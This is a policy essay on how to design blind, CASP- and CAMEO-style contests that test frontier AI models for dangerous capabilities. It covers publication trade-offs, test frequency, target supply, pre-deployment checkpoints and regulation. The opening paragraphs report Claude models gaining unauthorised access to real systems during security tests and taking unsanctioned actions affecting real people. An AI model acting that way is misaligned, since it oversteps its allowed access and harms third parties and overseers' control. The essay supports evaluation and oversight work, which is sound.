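Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them, but it overlooked some transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which happened in January, only in August, while gathering material for METR. Until then, a forecast of no such incidents in January would have appeared correct. The company later searched roughly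 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Scoring also requires the number of incidents and the total number of runs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected. Anthropic was still reviewing transcripts, so it may not have had final figures.

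The UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of the institute's own test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 10% and 36%. The institute had given the model a hacking task and internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use. Anthropic considers the misbehaviour in the four earlier incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but it has not given a rate that an outside assessor could check.

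## Publishing results safely and keeping pace with new models

Premise 7 of the proposal requires a dangerous-capability contest to publish its results and to do so in time. Both are harder than in structure prediction, where anyone can check the assessors' work against CASP's published data. A published attack may help somebody do harm, and full publication lets developers train their next models on the targets, which then can't be reused.

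For closed models, the second drawback is smaller than it seems. A developer that ran the test on its own computers has usually already received the targets, so keeping them secret afterwards withholds them only from its competitors.

### What a doubtful outsider could check

| Form of publication | What an outsider can verify | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full release after a delay | Everything, once the delay ends | The result, when the developer makes its decision |
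| A sample of harmless targets | The quality and difficulty of the sample | The other targets and the marking |
| Scores without targets | The arithmetic, and whether the scores fit those from other tests | The targets and the marking |
| Inspection by a few reviewers | Who the reviewers were and what they concluded | Their judgement, and whether they saw everything |

Delaying publication suits cyber security. For sensitive tasks, Cruz and Aji suggest waiting to publish, redacting the working parts of an attack, or coordinating disclosure with the people who must fix the flaw. After users have installed the fix, outsiders can rerun the test and check the targets against a hash published beforehand. But OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after its first warning about the model, and a safe delay could easily be longer. Delay helps little in biology, because a method for making a pathogen still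 works years later.

A sample of the targets is quicker to release, but an organiser can choose the best ones to show. Choosing the sample by public lottery after the test would prevent this, provided the organisers had hashed each target separately beforehand. If 10 of 100 targets were faulty, a random sample of ten would include at least one faulty target 67% of the time. But the lottery would have to leave out the dangerous targets, and the faults might be concentrated among them.

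Scores are more informative if organisers also publish a record of how the test ran. Cruz and Aji propose listing each entry's version, computing budget, timeouts, badly formatted answers and exclusions. In their example, 3 of 1,200 items timed out. If 300 had timed out, a low score would be a poor measure of the model's ability.

Reviewers can see material that is too dangerous to publish, but the Frontier Model Forum points out that reviewing documents cannot catch errors that appear only when a test runs. Repeating the test requires a nearly identical model and the exact original prompts and scoring rules, which reviewers often struggle to get. Few organisations are qualified to carry out these reviews, and without common technical standards their results are hard to compare.

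OpenAI's pilot with four outside assessors is an example of this approach. OpenAI set protocols for a secure workspace on its premises, conversations with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

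Access matters because a company can mislead by omission even when it publishes a great deal. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Organisers could combine the four forms. They could publish scores and run records immediately, release a random sample of harmless targets, and hold back the rest until they were safe to publish. Two teams of reviewers from different institutions could see everything and report separately. Outsiders still could not repeat the whole test, but they could check whether the two teams agreed.

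### A weekly blind test

In 2026, CASP allowed about seven months from its first target to its conference. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If a round as long as CASP's had opened on the day GPT-6 Astra was released, it would have ended in April 2027, months after GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

Protein science also has a much faster test, CAMEO (Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn), which has tested prediction servers every week since 2012. It relies on the Protein Data Bank, which publishes the sequences of new structures each Saturday and the structures the following Wednesday. CAMEO's *General Workflow* describes how software collects the sequences, filters out duplicates and easy targets, and sends the rest to the servers, which have 93 hours to reply. Scoring is also automatic. The targets are sealed rather than prospective, because the archive already holds the structures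 when the servers receive the sequences.

| | CASP | CAMEO |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between rounds | Two years | One week |
| Length of a round | About seven months | About four days |
| Targets in 2020 | 84 | 812 |
| Who interprets the results | Independent assessors | Readers, from several automatic scores |

A frequent contest needs spare targets. CAMEO selected 1,038 targets in 2020 but dropped about a fifth because the structures were of poor or uncertain quality or caused technical problems. The 2020 figures come from Robin, Haas and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Automated Model EvaluatiOn (CAMEO)*.

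CAMEO has since grown to about 160 targets a week, and its results show why fresh targets are useful. *Beyond Single Chains* (Robin, Škrinjar et al., 2025) reports that AlphaFold3 correctly placed about 40% of drug-like molecules on their proteins, well below its published result on a fixed test set. The model did worse on targets less similar to structures available for its training.

Offering more targets has not guaranteed more entrants. For protein complexes, the same paper compares three participants and AlphaFold3 on 516 targets that all four had attempted. Many developers now release a program for others to run instead of maintaining a server, and many cannot afford the computing power a server needs. CAMEO's organisers are considering running these programs themselves.

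CAMEO lets entrants register anonymous "development" servers, whose scores are visible to other developers but not to the public. This helps researchers improve unfinished programs, but in a safety test it would allow the same selective reporting as Chatbot Arena's private variants.

### Targets, staff and money

No archive publishes a weekly supply of dangerous-capability targets. The closest equivalent is the stream of newly repaired software flaws. Organisers could test all the models that are ready on a given day with the same targets, as CAMEO does. The number of targets they needed would then depend on how often they held a test, not on how many developers entered.

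Running the models is cheap compared with making the targets. At the median cost per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attacks on the simulated network Zero Energy cost about $2,000 in total, but the network took five months to build and secure. At that pace, having a new network ready every month would require five teams working in parallel.

Judging can also take many people. First Proof used about 30 expert referees for each batch of ten problems and completed three batches in 2026. The laboratory trial with novices took more than a year, so extra funding alone would not make it possible to run another between two model releases.

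Cruz and Aji would also divide the administration among four groups, with one each to set the rules, choose the tasks, run the models and write the report. This prevents any one group from controlling the whole result, but it requires more staff. CASP has struggled to keep its funding even for one round every two years, so a monthly contest would need a more secure source of money.

### Results that arrive before staff use the model

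A contest timed to a model's release comes too late to prevent harm during internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited staff use of a model built for long tasks had exposed new kinds of failure. OpenAI's existing tests had missed them, so the company paused access. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI later let some staff use the model again. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, but a contest held before staff had access might also have missed them, because nobody yet knew what to look for.

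Developers have begun to set earlier checkpoints. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During the research stage, OpenAI trains models without internet access and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The move to staff use is therefore a natural deadline for an outside test.

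Anthropic is trying a different kind of checkpoint. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short and wants developers to stop the race towards self-improving AI, which two weeks would hardly slow. The promise, as Häggström quotes it, covers only one kind of research and mentions no test that the model must pass.

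Two weeks is still long enough for some outside testing. AISI's light tests took one to two weeks, including checking and a report, and SecureBio gave OpenAI preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra after four days. A monthly contest would be less useful, because only about 47% of models would finish training in the 14 days before a test date. With weekly dates, every developer would have at least seven of the 14 days left to run the test and check the result.

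Fresh targets accumulate slowly. If 25 qualifying flaws appeared each month, about 12 would appear in 14 days. A model that failed on all 12 could still have a true success rate of up to 22%, at 95% confidence.

A single success in the first week would be enough to raise an alarm, so a fast test can justify restrictions long before it can justify removing them. Developers could let staff use the model under tight controls at first, and relax those controls only as the frozen model failed on more targets. CAMEO encourages entrants to keep old versions of their servers running alongside new ones. Doing the same with AI models would let evidence about one model build up over several rounds.

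### A periodic contest or a standing test

A periodic public contest would mainly check how well developers' routine evaluations work. Once a year, organisers could give several models new targets and compare the results with those evaluations. If developers had cleared a model based on routine tests and it then succeeded in the contest, they would know they needed better tests. Cruz and Aji likewise propose their Olympiad as an occasional exam alongside ordinary benchmarks.

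This arrangement would improve the quality of the contest because organisers would have months to make realistic targets, recruit referees and investigate odd results. They could also delay publication until it was safe. The contest could cover biology and model behaviour too, where assessors cannot automate most of the judging.

The weakness of using a contest to check routine tests is that confidence in those tests would rest on a few models. A contest might find nothing wrong with ten dangerous-looking models that developers had cleared. Even if the contest were perfect and the ten cases independent, the routine tests could still be wrong about as many as 26% of such models. The next generation of models might also have an ability that the routine tests had never had to detect.

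A standing blind test would apply to every frontier model before staff used it. Developers could not choose which models to enter, and the results would arrive in time to affect a decision. Regularly testing old and new models on the same targets would reveal sudden improvements. However, organisers would have to rely on targets that a computer can score, and developers would learn the format. If nobody checked the test against harder problems, it could give false reassurance for years.

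Protein science uses both a periodic contest, CASP, and a standing test, CAMEO. Many successful CASP entrants have used CAMEO to check their methods between rounds. For AI, the first standing test should be in cyber security, where targets are plentiful and scoring is largely automatic. In biology, a periodic contest is more realistic, with routine tests and outside reviewers covering the months between.

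### What the rules require

A standing test works only if developers cannot skip it, and current American rules give outsiders little power to make them take part. California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and system cards, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Anthropic proposes also requiring regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of those reports and of the developer's evaluations. Such a review would be useful, but it would not set new targets.

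Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests covering cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own position. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include testing, auditing and evaluators working inside companies. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence has encouraged similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

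The European Union's code of practice goes further on outside evaluation by calling for "appropriate" access, though that wording is loose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports a firmer commitment by OpenAI under EU rules to reconsider at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Results from a periodic contest could inform that review even if they came too late for the original release.
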